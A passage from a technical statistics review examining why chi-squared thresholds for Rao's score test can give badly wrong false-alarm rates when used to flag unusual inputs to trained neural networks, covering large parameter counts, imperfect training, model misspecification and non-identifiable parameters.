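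Users need thresholds in the far tail when normal inputs vastly outnumber unusual ones. Suppose 100 of a million readings are unusual and the test catches 90 of them. If its actual false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 normal readings, so 8% of its flags are correct. But the single-reading test flags 2.3% of normal readings at its nominal 0.1% threshold. At that rate, it would raise about 23,000 false alarms, and only 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

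### How many inputs a large model needs

Theorems that assume a fixed P are of little use for a network with more parameters than test inputs. Mathematicians have used geometry to study what happens when P grows with n. S is at most t exactly when the standardised sum Z, the vector whose squared length is S, lies in a ball of radius √t around the origin. The chi-squared approximation for S is therefore as accurate as the normal approximation for Z is on such balls.

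Fang and Koike (2020), in *Large-dimensional Central Limit Theorem with Fourth-moment Error Bounds*, prove that the error in any of these probabilities is at most

C[n^(−1/8) + (P/n)^(1/6)],

provided that the fourth moments of the standardised score's components stay bounded. The constant C is unspecified. The bound shrinks to zero when n grows faster than P, but very slowly. Even if C were 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 for a million parameters would take more than 6 × 10¹³ inputs. For n = 1 the second term alone would be 10, and a bound above 1 says nothing about a probability. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, as it is for a normal model with unknown mean, where it is zero.

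Fang and Koike also show that the condition P/n → 0 is necessary in general. In their counterexample, each standardised score is a standard normal vector multiplied by an independent random factor e with mean zero and variance 1. K then equals P(P + 2) times the mean of e⁴, so the error term relative to 2P is

Var(e²)(P + 2)/(2n).

Bounded fourth moments for each component do not keep this term small, because all the components of one score grow together.

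Studies of network training offer some direct evidence about how single-input scores are distributed, because the gradient of the training loss is the score with its sign reversed when a network is trained by maximum likelihood. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) plots the gradient for one weight of a shallow network just after random initialisation. Across single examples, the distribution has two peaks and is clearly not normal. When the gradient is averaged over batches of 30 images, its distribution looks close enough to normal that the authors call the approximation reasonable.

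That result concerns one weight, whereas S combines all of them. Panigrahi (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, points out that gradient vectors have so many dimensions that a joint normal approximation may need very large batches. The batch size needed also differs between layers. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) measured the share of weights in each layer whose gradient noise passed as normal. That share rose with batch size in the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet, but it was much lower in some AlexNet layers than in others. A batch of 30 or a good result in one layer is therefore not enough to validate a chi-squared threshold for the whole network.

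### Corrections for small samples

Statisticians have long known that the score test can be inaccurate in small samples, and they have derived corrections for it. P. Harris worked out the leading error of the chi-squared approximation in 1985. In 1991 G. M. Cordeiro and S. L. P. Ferrari turned the result into a corrected statistic, and Chandra and Mukerjee (1991), in *Bartlett-type modification for Rao's efficient score statistic*, proposed modifications for a wider class of tests. Cordeiro and Ferrari's version is

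S* = S[1 − (a + bS + cS²)],

where a, b and c shrink in proportion to 1/n. The correction reduces the error of the approximation from order 1/n to order n^(−3/2).

The chi-squared distribution works well for the score test in small regression models. da Silva-Júnior, da Silva and Ferrari (2014), in *mdscore*, simulated a normal regression with six coefficients and 20 observations, and tested whether three of the coefficients were zero. At a nominal 5% level, the uncorrected score test rejected a true null hypothesis 6.5% of the time and the corrected test 4.8%. The likelihood-ratio and Wald tests rejected it much more often, 12.9% and 18.8% of the time.

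The uncorrected test gets worse as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations. *Small-sample corrections for score tests in Birnbaum–Saunders regressions* (Lemonte and Ferrari, 2009) studied a regression model for the lifetimes of materials under stress. With 25 observations, the uncorrected test at the nominal 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis 4.7% of the time when the model had three coefficients and 12.4% of the time when it had ten. The correction reduced the 12.4% to 6.0%. Each test concerned only two coefficients, so most of the distortion came from estimating the others.

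None of this applies to flagging one input with a network. The coefficients a, b and c depend on joint cumulants (generalised variances and covariances) of the log-likelihood's derivatives up to fourth order, and a network with a million weights has about 4 × 10²² distinct combinations of four weights. The software described by da Silva-Júnior and colleagues also requires fewer model coefficients than observations, and a single input is only one observation.

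Even where the correction is easy to compute, it can fail completely at n = 1. Take a normal model with known mean and unknown variance, for which a single reading gives S = (z² − 1)²/2. The formula becomes

S* = S[1 − (3 − 11S + 2S²)/9].

This is negative whenever S exceeds 6, which happens for every reading more than 2.11 standard deviations from the mean. The corrected test would rate the most extreme readings as the least suspicious. Both papers on regression models warn of this kind of behaviour. Lemonte and Ferrari note that S* can fall as S rises, and da Silva-Júnior and colleagues' software prints a warning when a large S produces a negative S*.

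Corrections that assume a fixed P can also fail when P is a substantial fraction of n, however large both are. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017), a standard small-sample correction did not remove the mismatch between the likelihood-ratio statistic for a single coefficient and the chi-squared distribution, because in this setting the statistic converges to a chi-squared variable multiplied by a constant other than 1.

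Simulation avoids the expansion. Lemonte and Ferrari generated 600 artificial data sets from the fitted model, computed S for each and used the 95th percentile as the threshold. With 30 observations and nine coefficients, this test rejected 4.7% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the chi-squared threshold and 5.7% for the corrected statistic. The same procedure works for a single input, since a user can generate inputs one at a time and record S for each. It does not require S to follow a distribution of any particular shape, but the threshold is correct only for inputs that follow the fitted model. Bergamin and colleagues avoid that condition by computing p-values from normal data kept out of training.

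## What changes when the parameters were fitted, and only approximately?

Rao's theorem does not cover the case of a trained network, where θ₀ is an estimate. *Three Score and 15 Years (1948-2023) of Rao’s Score Test* states the chi-squared result with P degrees of freedom for a θ₀ specified in advance. Rao's composite case allows for estimates, but they come from the tested data and reduce the degrees of freedom. Dauncey and colleagues write that S follows a chi-squared distribution with P degrees of freedom if the parameters are maximum-likelihood estimates, which is the wrong condition for the theorem. They also write that deep generative models perform a form of approximate maximum-likelihood estimation, which is fair for models trained on an exact likelihood.

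A flagging test fits all P parameters to one data set, of m observations, and tests another, of n. The chi-squared distribution can still be a good approximation, but only if m is much larger than both n and P and the optimiser comes close enough to the maximum.

### An exact fit to m examples

Let θ* be the true parameter, and let Uₘ and Uₙ be the summed scores of the training examples and the new inputs at θ*. Near θ*, the summed training score at θ is approximately Uₘ − mI(θ − θ*). The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ makes this zero, so

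θ̂ − θ* ≈ (mI)⁻¹Uₘ.

At θ̂ the summed score of the new inputs is therefore approximately

Uₙ − nI(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ Uₙ − (n/m)Uₘ.

The two terms are independent, with covariances nI and (n²/m)I, so their sum has covariance n(1 + n/m)I. So when P is fixed and n and m are both large, S approximately follows the distribution of (1 + n/m) times a chi-squared variable with P degrees of freedom. For the laboratory instrument with known σ, this distribution is exact for every n and m.

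The inflation raises the mean of S by Pn/m, while the standard deviation of a chi-squared variable is √(2P). A given ratio n/m therefore does more damage when there are more parameters. For a nominal 5% test, the approximation gives these false-alarm rates:

| n/m | P = 1 | P = 100 | P = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.2% | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 17% |
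| 0.0001 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

The last column requires n and m far above 10,000. Dividing S by 1 + n/m removes the inflation. The result is, to the same accuracy, the statistic Rao used to compare the blood groups of his two samples.

These rates are averages over possible training sets, but a user has only one. Once θ̂ is fixed, S has a noncentral distribution, whose noncentrality depends on how far this particular θ̂ is from θ*. Suppose the instrument's mean is estimated from m readings and the user tests batches of n = m. If the fitted mean is exactly right, the false-alarm rate is 5%. If it is one standard error off, the rate is 17%, and at two standard errors it is 52%. The rate is the same for every batch, and the user can't determine it from the chi-squared table.

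At θ̂ the training scores sum to zero, but the individual scores do not vanish. When m is much larger than P, the score of a single training example still has a covariance close to I, so its S is near P on average, much like that of a fresh input. Dauncey and colleagues instead expect a converged network to have a flat gradient at its training points.

### How far the fitted model is from the truth

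The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density p* to the fitted density is

D = mean of [log p*(x) − log p(x; θ₀)],

where the mean is over normal inputs x. It is zero if the two densities agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. If p* belongs to the model family and θ₀ is close to θ*, a Taylor expansion gives D ≈ ½(θ₀ − θ*)ᵀI(θ₀ − θ*). The noncentrality of S is n times the same quadratic form without the ½, so

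λ ≈ 2nD.

This formula can be used to predict false alarms from a figure that researchers routinely report. Suppose a model of 3,072-dimensional images is 0.01 bits per dimension worse than the true distribution. That gap is only 0.3% of Glow's 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, but it totals 30.7 bits, or about 21 nats, per image. For a single image, λ is then about 43.

Whether a shift of 43 matters depends on P, because the standard deviation is √(2P). With 100 parameters the standard deviation is 14, and the nominal 5% test would flag about 83% of normal images. With a million parameters it is 1,414, and the shift would be barely noticeable. But λ grows with the batch size. Even with a million parameters, a batch of 33 images would shift the mean of S by one standard deviation. With a batch of 100, the test would flag about 91% of normal batches, assuming that S followed the noncentral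 chi-squared distribution.

The result for a single image is too reassuring, because the formula leaves something out. Let ḡ and C be the mean and covariance of one normal input's score at θ₀. The exact mean of S is then

tr(I⁻¹C) + nḡᵀI⁻¹ḡ,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second term is approximately λ. The formula treats the first as if it were P, which is only right if C equals I. The noncentral limit, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states it, is for departures that shrink like 1/√n, and for these C approaches I. With n = 1 nothing forces C towards I, and an error in the fit can change C by more than it changes ḡ.

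A simple image model shows how much this can matter. Its 3,072 coordinates are independent and normal, each with its own fitted mean and standard deviation, so P = 6,144. For a single image, each coordinate adds (1 + z⁴)/2 to S, where z is the coordinate's distance from its fitted mean in fitted standard deviations. The last three rows of the table below all have a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension, for which the noncentral formula predicts a mean S of 6,187.

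| Error in the fitted model | Mean of S for one normal image | Normal images flagged by the nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,144 | about 24% |
| Every mean is off by 0.12 standard deviations | 6,272 | about 41% |
| True standard deviations are 8.4% larger than fitted | 7,908 | nearly all |
| True standard deviations are 8.2% smaller than fitted | 4,808 | almost none |

The same loss of likelihood can therefore lead to many false alarms or to none. In the last case, the test would also miss many unusual images, because their S would have to make up the missing 1,336 just to reach P.

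The approximation λ ≈ 2nD is unsafe when the user tests only a few inputs or when D is large for each input. A gap of 21 nats means the true density of a typical image is more than a billion times the fitted density, which is a large departure. Part of D may also arise because the model family doesn't contain the true distribution, and longer training can't remove that part.

### Training choices that leave a nonzero gradient

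The average score of the training data is zero at an exact maximum of the likelihood. Most networks are trained in ways that keep this average from being zero, even with a perfect optimiser.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, is the easiest case to calculate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* that it amounts to adding γ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector to the training loss. At the new minimum the average training score is γθ, so moving any nonzero weight slightly further from zero would still raise the training likelihood. Suppose the instrument has σ = 2, its training readings average 10, which is also the true mean, and γ = 0.01. The fitted mean is then 10/1.04 = 9.62. With this error, the nominal 5% test flags 5.4% of normal single readings and 49% of normal batches of 100.

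Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, but the finished network uses every part. Training therefore pushes the average gradient of the thinned networks toward zero, while the full network's average gradient is generally not zero. For example, if dropout in a one-weight regression sets the input to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise, the best weight under dropout is half the maximum-likelihood estimate. The effect should be much smaller in a wide network with many overlapping inputs.

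With early stopping, a user halts training when the likelihood of held-out data stops rising. The held-out log-likelihood then has zero slope along the training path, but it can still slope in every other direction. The training gradient is usually nonzero too. *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance* shows that, in a correctly specified model, the squared distance between the exact estimate and the truth, measured with the curvature of the log-likelihood, is of order P/m. If P/m is large, an exact fit can be further from the truth than one that stopped early, so a zero training gradient doesn't guarantee correct false-alarm rates.

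Mini-batch noise arises because each training step uses the gradient from a small random batch. At a constant learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step), the weights keep moving. Once their distribution has settled, their average movement is zero, so the gradient of the training loss averages to zero over time, but it usually isn't zero at the step where training ends. Saving the weights a few hundred steps later would give a different θ₀ and a different S for the same input.

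Models trained on a lower bound have another problem, because the bound and the log-likelihood generally peak at different parameter values. A variational autoencoder maximises log p(x; θ) minus a gap, which measures how badly the encoder approximates the distribution of the model's hidden variables. At the maximum of the bound, the average score over the training data equals the average gradient of the gap, which is generally not zero. Differentiating the bound instead gives a gradient that does average zero over the training data, but this gradient is not a score, so the proof that a score has mean zero under the model does not apply.

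For diffusion models, even the bound is slow to compute. Dauncey and colleagues estimate that it takes about a minute per image, so they differentiate only one of its terms, the log-density of an image given a copy with one step of noise added. Maximising a sum makes the gradient of the whole sum zero, but generally not the gradient of each term. The gradients in their statistic can therefore have a nonzero average even after perfect training.

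### Do trained networks reach stationary points?

A stationary point is a set of weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. Zhang and colleagues tested whether large networks reach one by training ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data). The loss settled each time they held the learning rate constant, but the norm of the full gradient stayed roughly unchanged. This gradient is the average score of the training data with its sign reversed.

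They then ruled out several simple explanations. Lower learning rates gave larger gradient norms. One run extended to 300 epochs made no clear progress after about the 50th, and its gradient norm didn't fall. Sampling error could also have inflated the estimate, because an average over few images has a larger norm than the true gradient. On ImageNet, the estimate fell from 2.68 with the smallest batches but had levelled off at 0.70 by about 164,000 images. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on Wikipedia text, showed the same pattern, although its loss function is smooth.

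An optimiser can also fail to reach a stationary point even without random noise. Zhang and colleagues ran plain gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. With a learning rate of 0.01 it converged quickly, but with 0.04 it kept jumping between a few points, and the gradient never settled at zero. They also proved that the average change in a network's loss can vanish over a long run while the gradient does not. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the average score is zero.

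How much an average gradient with norm 0.70 would distort S depends on its direction. In the ImageNet experiment, the root-mean-square distance of single-image gradients from their average was about 9. If the deviations were equally large in every direction, and the matrix I matched their covariance, the average gradient would add (0.70/9)² × P, or about 0.6% of P, to the mean of S for a single input. With a million parameters that is about 6,000, more than four chi-squared standard deviations. If the average gradient instead lay along a direction that contained nearly all the variation, it would add only about 0.006. To find the actual shift, a user would have to compute ḡᵀI⁻¹ḡ, preferably on held-out data.

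The gradient did go to zero when Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to overfitting, since a network that predicts every training label almost perfectly has almost no gradient at any training example. Dauncey and colleagues expect a near-zero gradient, but here it does not help the chi-squared approximation, because memorising the training labels shrinks the scores of training images but not necessarily those of new images.

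Theoretical work supports this. Chaudhari and Soatto prove in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* that mini-batch training in effect minimises a loss that generally differs from the original one, and that its most likely paths resemble closed loops. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) considers weights that oscillate endlessly, and argues that averages over time will generally depend on where training began, although certain properties of the network's predictions can settle into a distribution that doesn't. S depends on the weights as well as the predictions, so stable predictions don't guarantee a stable S. These studies examined mostly classifiers and language models, so the image generators used for flagging could behave better or worse.

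### Neyman's correction for rough estimates

In 1959, Jerzy Neyman introduced the C(α) test, a score test for some parameters ψ that works with rough estimates of the others, η. It uses a corrected score, U_ψ − I_ψη I_ηη⁻¹ U_η, evaluated at the hypothesised ψ and the estimated η. This expression approximates the score for ψ after an exact fit of η. If the estimate of η is off by a small amount e, the mean of U_ψ shifts by −nI_ψη e and the mean of U_η by −nI_ηη e. These shifts cancel in the corrected score, leaving only effects of order e². The error in the estimate must still shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the estimate need not maximise the likelihood or any other function.

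Suppose that in the regression y = ψx + ηw + noise, x, w and the noise have variance 1, and x and w have correlation 0.6. With 100 observations, an estimate of η that is 0.2 too high shifts U_ψ by −12, which is more than its standard deviation of 10. A test that uses U_ψ alone, with variance 100, would reject a true null hypothesis 22% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Subtracting 0.6U_η from U_ψ removes the shift.

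Shedden and Ekvall (2026), in *Near-boundary asymptotics for profile score statistics*, show that the corrected statistic equals the ordinary score statistic if U_η is zero at the estimate, or if the scores for ψ and η are uncorrelated. Otherwise the difference can be large. They simulated counts from a Poisson model with extra zeros, whose share was at or near its lower bound of zero. The best permitted estimate then often lies on that bound, where U_η need not be zero. Nominal 95% confidence intervals from the ordinary score statistic contained the true Poisson mean only 79% of the time in the worst case. They prove that the corrected statistic can still have a chi-squared limiting distribution even when the estimate often lies on the bound.

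This correction can't help when the test covers every weight in a network. The null hypothesis θ′ = θ₀ then specifies all P parameters, so there are no nuisance parameters η and nothing to subtract. Testing only the last layer would make the other weights nuisance parameters, but the hypothesised values for the last layer would still be rough estimates, and the user would need I_ηη⁻¹ for all the other weights.

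Neyman's correction is useful under a different null hypothesis, that the new inputs and the training examples share the same parameter value, whatever it is. The test is then for a difference between their parameters, and the shared value is the nuisance parameter. The correction amounts to comparing the average score of the new inputs with that of the training examples, both computed at the same rough θ₀. An error in θ₀ shifts both averages equally and cancels. After an exact fit, the training average is zero and the statistic reduces to S divided by 1 + n/m.

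For a network that has memorised its training data, the second average would have to come from held-out normal inputs. Even then, the subtraction removes only the effect of ḡ and can't correct C, which caused most of the problem in the image model with wrong standard deviations. The theory also assumes a fixed P and an error in θ₀ of order 1/√m, and trained networks may not satisfy either assumption.

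### When parameters are as numerous as training examples

If P grows in proportion to m, an exact maximum-likelihood estimate no longer approaches the truth. Linear regression shows what this does to the score test. Suppose the P input variables are normal with a known covariance matrix, the noise variance is known, and the user fits the coefficients by least squares to m examples. The mean of S for n fresh observations is then exactly

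P[1 + (n + P + 1)/(m − P − 1)],

provided that m exceeds P + 1. When n is much larger than P and m is much larger than both, this is close to P(1 + n/m). For a single observation, however, the inflation depends almost entirely on P/m. With m = 4,000 and P = 1,200, the mean of S is 43% above P, whereas 1 + n/m would suggest an increase of 0.025%. The nominal 5% test flags about 39% of normal observations. It would flag about 30% even at the true coefficients, because a single score is far from normal.

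*The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* analyses a related problem. A researcher fits a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome to m observations, then uses the likelihood-ratio statistic on those same observations to test whether a fixed number of coefficients are zero. The paper assumes that the input variables are normally distributed and that all the true coefficients are zero. When P/m is below 1/2, the statistic's limiting distribution is that of a chi-squared variable multiplied by a factor greater than 1 that depends only on P/m. The factor is about 1.5 when P/m = 0.3.

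Simulations with 4,000 observations and 1,200 coefficients confirm the size of the error. They produced 480,000 p-values, all for true null hypotheses:

| Nominal rejection rate | Ordinary chi-squared | Standard small-sample correction | Rescaled chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.75% | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The extra factor arises because the coefficient estimates vary more than classical theory predicts. Once P/m exceeds 1/2, usually no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because some combination of the input variables separates the two outcomes perfectly and the likelihood keeps rising as the coefficients grow. *A Modern Theory for High-dimensional Cox Regression Models* (2022) finds a similar need for rescaling in a standard model of survival times.

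In the same logistic model, the score test does not have this problem when nothing is fitted. Testing whether all P coefficients are zero requires only the score at zero, where each observation contributes half its input vector with a random sign. A normal vector with a random sign is still normal, so S has an exact chi-squared distribution with P degrees of freedom for any m and P, provided the researcher knows the covariance of the input variables. The distortion in the likelihood-ratio test therefore comes from estimating the coefficients, not from a large P alone.

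When a score test involves many estimates, the known results depend on special structure. *A General Theory of Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Regions* (2014) explains that with very many nuisance parameters, the score at their estimates has no simple limiting distribution, whether or not the estimates include a penalty. *Score function-based tests for ultrahigh-dimensional linear models* (2022) obtains a usable normal limit even when both the tested and the nuisance coefficients vastly outnumber the observations. This result requires a linear model, limits on how many nuisance coefficients matter, and weak correlation between the two groups of variables. *Tests for large dimensional covariance structure based on Rao's score test* (Jiang, 2015) uses results on large random matrices to correct Rao's test for the covariance matrix of many variables. The corrected test works even when there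 are far more variables than observations.

Without such corrections, the number of parameters must be small relative to the number of observations. Stephen Portnoy proved in 1988 that, for one broad class of models, the chi-squared approximation to the likelihood-ratio test of a simple null hypothesis holds if P^(3/2)/m approaches zero. *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon* (2020) describes the approximation as reliable with 100 observations and up to five parameters. For 50,000 training images, Portnoy's condition would require P to be well below 1,400. The Glow model that Dauncey and colleagues used has about 44 million parameters.

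## What if the model is wrong or its parameters are not identifiable?

Small batches and imperfect training cause errors that usually shrink with more data. Two other problems remain however much data the user collects. If the model family doesn't contain the distribution that generated the normal data, the limiting distribution of S is not chi-squared. If some parameters have no effect on the model's distribution, S can still have a chi-squared limit with fewer degrees of freedom, but only for a parameter value that the user fixed in advance.

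### A wrong model changes the covariance of the score

When the model family does not contain the true density p*, there is usually still a best parameter value, θ*, which maximises the average log-likelihood of normal inputs and therefore minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p*. With P fixed, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches θ* as m grows. The mean score at θ* is still zero, because the average log-likelihood has zero slope at its maximum.

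The covariance of the score is generally different. Let J be its covariance at θ* when inputs come from p*, whereas I is its covariance when they come from the model. The central limit theorem now gives U/√n a normal limit with covariance J, and S tends to

w₁z₁² + w₂z₂² + … + w_P z_P²,

where the z's are independent standard normal variables and the weights w are the eigenvalues of I⁻¹J. If the model is right, every weight is 1 and the sum is chi-squared. Otherwise its mean is the sum of the weights, and its variance is twice the sum of their squares.

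Suppose the model for the laboratory instrument fixes the variance at 1, but the readings are normally distributed with variance 2. The score is x − θ, so I = 1 and J = 2, and S is twice a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The nominal 5% test flags a batch when the chi-squared variable exceeds 3.84/2 = 1.92, which happens for 16.6% of ordinary batches. The nominal 1% test flags 6.9% of them, and the nominal 0.1% test flags 2.0%. If the true variance were 0.5, the nominal 5% test would flag only 0.6%. These rates don't depend on the number of readings in a batch.

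When a model has several parameters, their weights can differ. Suppose a user fits the mean and standard deviation of a normal model to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With enough data, the fitted values approach the true mean and standard deviation. The weight for the mean is 1, so misjudging the shape doesn't distort that part of the test. For the standard deviation, Boos gives a weight of (α₄ − 1)/2, where α₄ is the average fourth power of the standardised data. Since α₄ is 3 for normal data and 6 for Laplace data, the weight here is 2.5 instead of 1. The nominal 5% test of both parameters then flags 17.8% of large batches drawn from the same Laplace distribution. For uniform data, α₄ is 1.8 and the test flags only 2.0%.

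Like other small errors, a difference between J and I has a larger effect when P is large. With a million parameters, if J were only 0.5% larger than I in every direction, the nominal 5% test would flag about 97% of normal batches.

Misspecification can also give the score a nonzero mean when the test covers only some of the parameters. In *A robust score test of homogeneity for zero inflated count data*, Mawella, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied tests for excess zeros in counts. Such a test compares the observed zeros with those expected under a baseline distribution, such as a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on other variables. In the paper's simulations, the tests could reject true null hypotheses far too often when the formula for the baseline mean was wrong. A wrong formula can predict too few zeros even when there is no separate source of them.

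### Replacing I with the covariance of real scores

The generalized score test corrects the covariance by using an estimate Ĵ of J instead of I:

S_G = Uᵀ(nĴ)⁻¹U.

If Ĵ approaches J and J has an inverse, S_G has a chi-squared limit with P degrees of freedom whether or not the model is right. For the instrument whose readings have variance 2, S_G is n(x̄ − θ₀)²/2, and the nominal 5% test flags 5% of normal batches. Halbert White published a general version for composite null hypotheses in 1982. Boos reduces the versions to one rule, which is to find the score's large-sample covariance under the null hypothesis, estimate it, and scale the score by a generalized inverse of the estimate.

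With nuisance parameters η, the correction needs two matrices. Let H be minus the mean second derivative of the log-likelihood, which equals both I and J when the model is right. Neyman's corrected score for the tested parameters ψ is now U_ψ − A U_η, with A = H_ψη H_ηη⁻¹. The covariance of this expression depends on J and equals

n(J_ψψ − A J_ηψ − J_ψη Aᵀ + A J_ηη Aᵀ).

When H and J both equal I, it reduces to the formula for a correct model.

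Boos gives an example from dose-response experiments, in which researchers count how many subjects react at each dose. The usual score test assumes that subjects react independently. If they come in clusters, such as litters of animals, the counts vary more than they would under the binomial model. With litters of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between littermates, the variance is 1.9 times the binomial value, and the nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 15.5% of the time. The generalized score test only replaces the binomial variance with the variance observed between clusters. The likelihood-ratio statistic has no equally simple correction, because its limit under a wrong model is generally a weighted sum of chi-squared variables with unknown weights.

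A user can estimate J by averaging uuᵀ, the product of a score with its own transpose, over held-out normal inputs. This average is an empirical Fisher computed on held-out rather than training data. Researchers often use the empirical Fisher to approximate I, but when the model is wrong, the empirical Fisher approaches J instead, which is the better matrix for controlling false alarms. White also proposed comparing estimates of H and J to check the model. For the instrument with the wrong variance, H is 1 and J is 2, so using H would not correct the test.

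The correction changes the null hypothesis. In the ordinary test, the null is that the new inputs follow the fitted model, so rejecting 16.6% of batches with the wrong variance is reasonable. In the generalized test, the null is only that the mean score at θ₀ is zero, which is true of any source with the same best-fitting parameters. For example, a faulty instrument might produce only two values but keep the right mean and variance. In large batches, the test would flag it no more often than a working instrument.

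The test's remaining power also depends on which data are used to estimate J. If the fault raises the variance from 2 to 8 and the user keeps Ĵ = 2 from normal readings, the nominal 5% test flags 33% of faulty batches. If the user instead re-estimates J from each tested batch, the test flags only about 5% of large faulty batches, because the larger variance raises the denominator as well as the numerator. When n = 1, Ĵ ensures that S_G has the right mean but does not make its distribution chi-squared.

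### Expected, observed and empirical information

Three matrices can serve as the information in a score test. The expected information is nI, calculated from the model. The observed information is minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood of the tested data. The empirical information is the sum of uuᵀ over the tested data. The three can differ greatly when the null hypothesis is false. Textbooks often treat them as interchangeable because, divided by n, they all approach I when the null hypothesis is true and the model is correct.

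The Cauchy distribution shows the difference, since its S rises and then falls as the data move away from θ₀. For a reading at distance d from θ₀, the observed information is 2(1 − d²)/(1 + d²)², which is negative when |d| > 1. The table gives the statistic for 25 readings from a Cauchy distribution centred δ units above θ₀, with the score and each information matrix set to their average values.

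| δ | Expected information | Observed information | Empirical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 10.7 | −90 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | −52 | 16.4 |

With the observed information, a user who rejects only above 3.84 would miss the two larger shifts. In real batches the observed information varies around a value near zero, so the statistic can be large and positive in one batch and large and negative in the next. The empirical version does best at δ = 10, so scaling by the tested data isn't always harmful in a batch of this size.

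*Negative Score Test Statistic* (Morgan, Palmer and Ridout, 2007) showed how negative values arise when testing for extra zeros in Poisson counts. In the same issue of *The American Statistician*, David Freedman asked how the score test can be inconsistent, meaning that its power does not approach 1 as the sample grows. According to *A Note on Inconsistency of the Score Test* (Sumathi and Rao, 2011), he traced this to the observed information, which can imply negative variances at the restricted estimate. He also found that the test can fail if the average likelihood equation has spurious solutions.

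Karavarsamis, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2018), in *How can the score test be consistent?*, proposed treating a negative score statistic as evidence against the null hypothesis. They simulated surveys of an animal species in two regions, with 50 sites per region and three visits per site. An observer detected the species on half of the visits to an occupied site. The species occupied 80% of sites in the first region, and its occupancy was lower by a proportion R in the second. The likelihood-ratio test, the Wald test and the score test with expected information all gained power as R rose. The score test with observed information lost power sharply once R passed about 0.4. At R = 0.8, its statistic was positive in only 1,569 of 50,000 simulated data sets.

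Their new rule rejects when the statistic is above 3.84 or below zero. It restored the test's power, which then mostly exceeded that of the other tests. It barely changed the false-alarm rate because almost every statistic was positive when R = 0. Sumathi and Rao instead recommend expected information, and advise users who get a negative value to switch to a likelihood-ratio or Wald test. In their simulations of counts with extra zeros, some power curves rose and fell irregularly in small samples even with expected information. Negative statistics, which they blame, can't be the cause because expected information is a covariance matrix and so never makes the statistic negative.

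Rejecting negative values would be useless for single inputs. For one reading from the two-parameter instrument, with z its standardised distance from the mean, the observed information is

(1/σ²) × [1, 2z; 2z, 3z² − 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its determinant is −(1 + z²)/σ⁴, so one of its eigenvalues is always negative. Inserting the score (z, z² − 1)/σ gives a statistic of exactly −1 for every reading, however ordinary or extreme. The proposed rule would flag all of them. Its low false-alarm rate depends on having enough data under the null hypothesis to make the observed information positive.

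### The tested data cannot provide the scale

The empirical version has a different limitation. With one parameter it is

(u₁ + … + uₙ)² / (u₁² + … + uₙ²),

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this never exceeds n, the same limit as in the test of the instrument's mean with unknown σ. A single input has a statistic of u²/u² = 1 unless its score is zero, so the test can't distinguish an extreme input from an ordinary one.

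Extra parameters make this worse. Let V be the matrix whose n rows are the scores of the tested inputs. The statistic is the squared length of the projection of a vector of n ones onto the column space of V, so it is again at most n. If the number of parameters P is at least n and the scores are linearly independent, the columns span all n dimensions and the statistic equals n for every batch. For a network with a million weights, the statistic would usually be 100 for both a batch of 100 normal images and a batch of 100 images of noise.

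Subtracting the average score before computing the variance removes the bound of n in the one-parameter case, but the variance is then zero when there is only one input. The statistic can also still be bounded in other cases. Field, Pang and Welsh (2012), in *On the Boundedness and Nonmonotonicity of Generalized Score Statistics*, studied a test of the slope in a simple linear regression after failing to compute confidence intervals from generalized score statistics.

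The ordinary score statistic rises steadily as the hypothesised slope moves away from the estimate, but levels off at n, the number of observations. Boos's generalized statistic levels off at n divided by the average fourth power of the standardised input variable. If that average is 3, as for normally distributed inputs, 10 observations give a limit of 3.3, and the 5% test cannot reject an extremely wrong slope. The generalized statistic also usually rises to a peak and then falls, so a worse hypothesis can look more plausible. A version that subtracts the average score has a higher limit but the same kind of peak. All the limits grow in proportion to n, so the problem fades in large samples.

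A flagging test must therefore take its scaling matrix from the model, which gives I, or from separate normal data, which give J. The user has to fix this matrix before seeing the tested input. Otherwise an unusual input enlarges the test statistic's denominator along with its numerator.

### When a parameter has no effect

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions. Consider

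y = a tanh(bx) + noise,

where x and the noise are standard normal. This is a neural network with one hidden unit, b being the weight into the unit and a the weight out of it. If e is the difference between y and a tanh(bx), the score has components

e tanh(bx) for a, and e a x(1 − tanh²(bx)) for b.

When a = 0, the hidden unit does not affect the output, so changing b does nothing. The second component of the score is then zero for every observation, so I has no inverse. The same happens to the first component when b = 0. Every point on the lines a = 0 and b = 0 describes the same distribution, in which y is pure noise.

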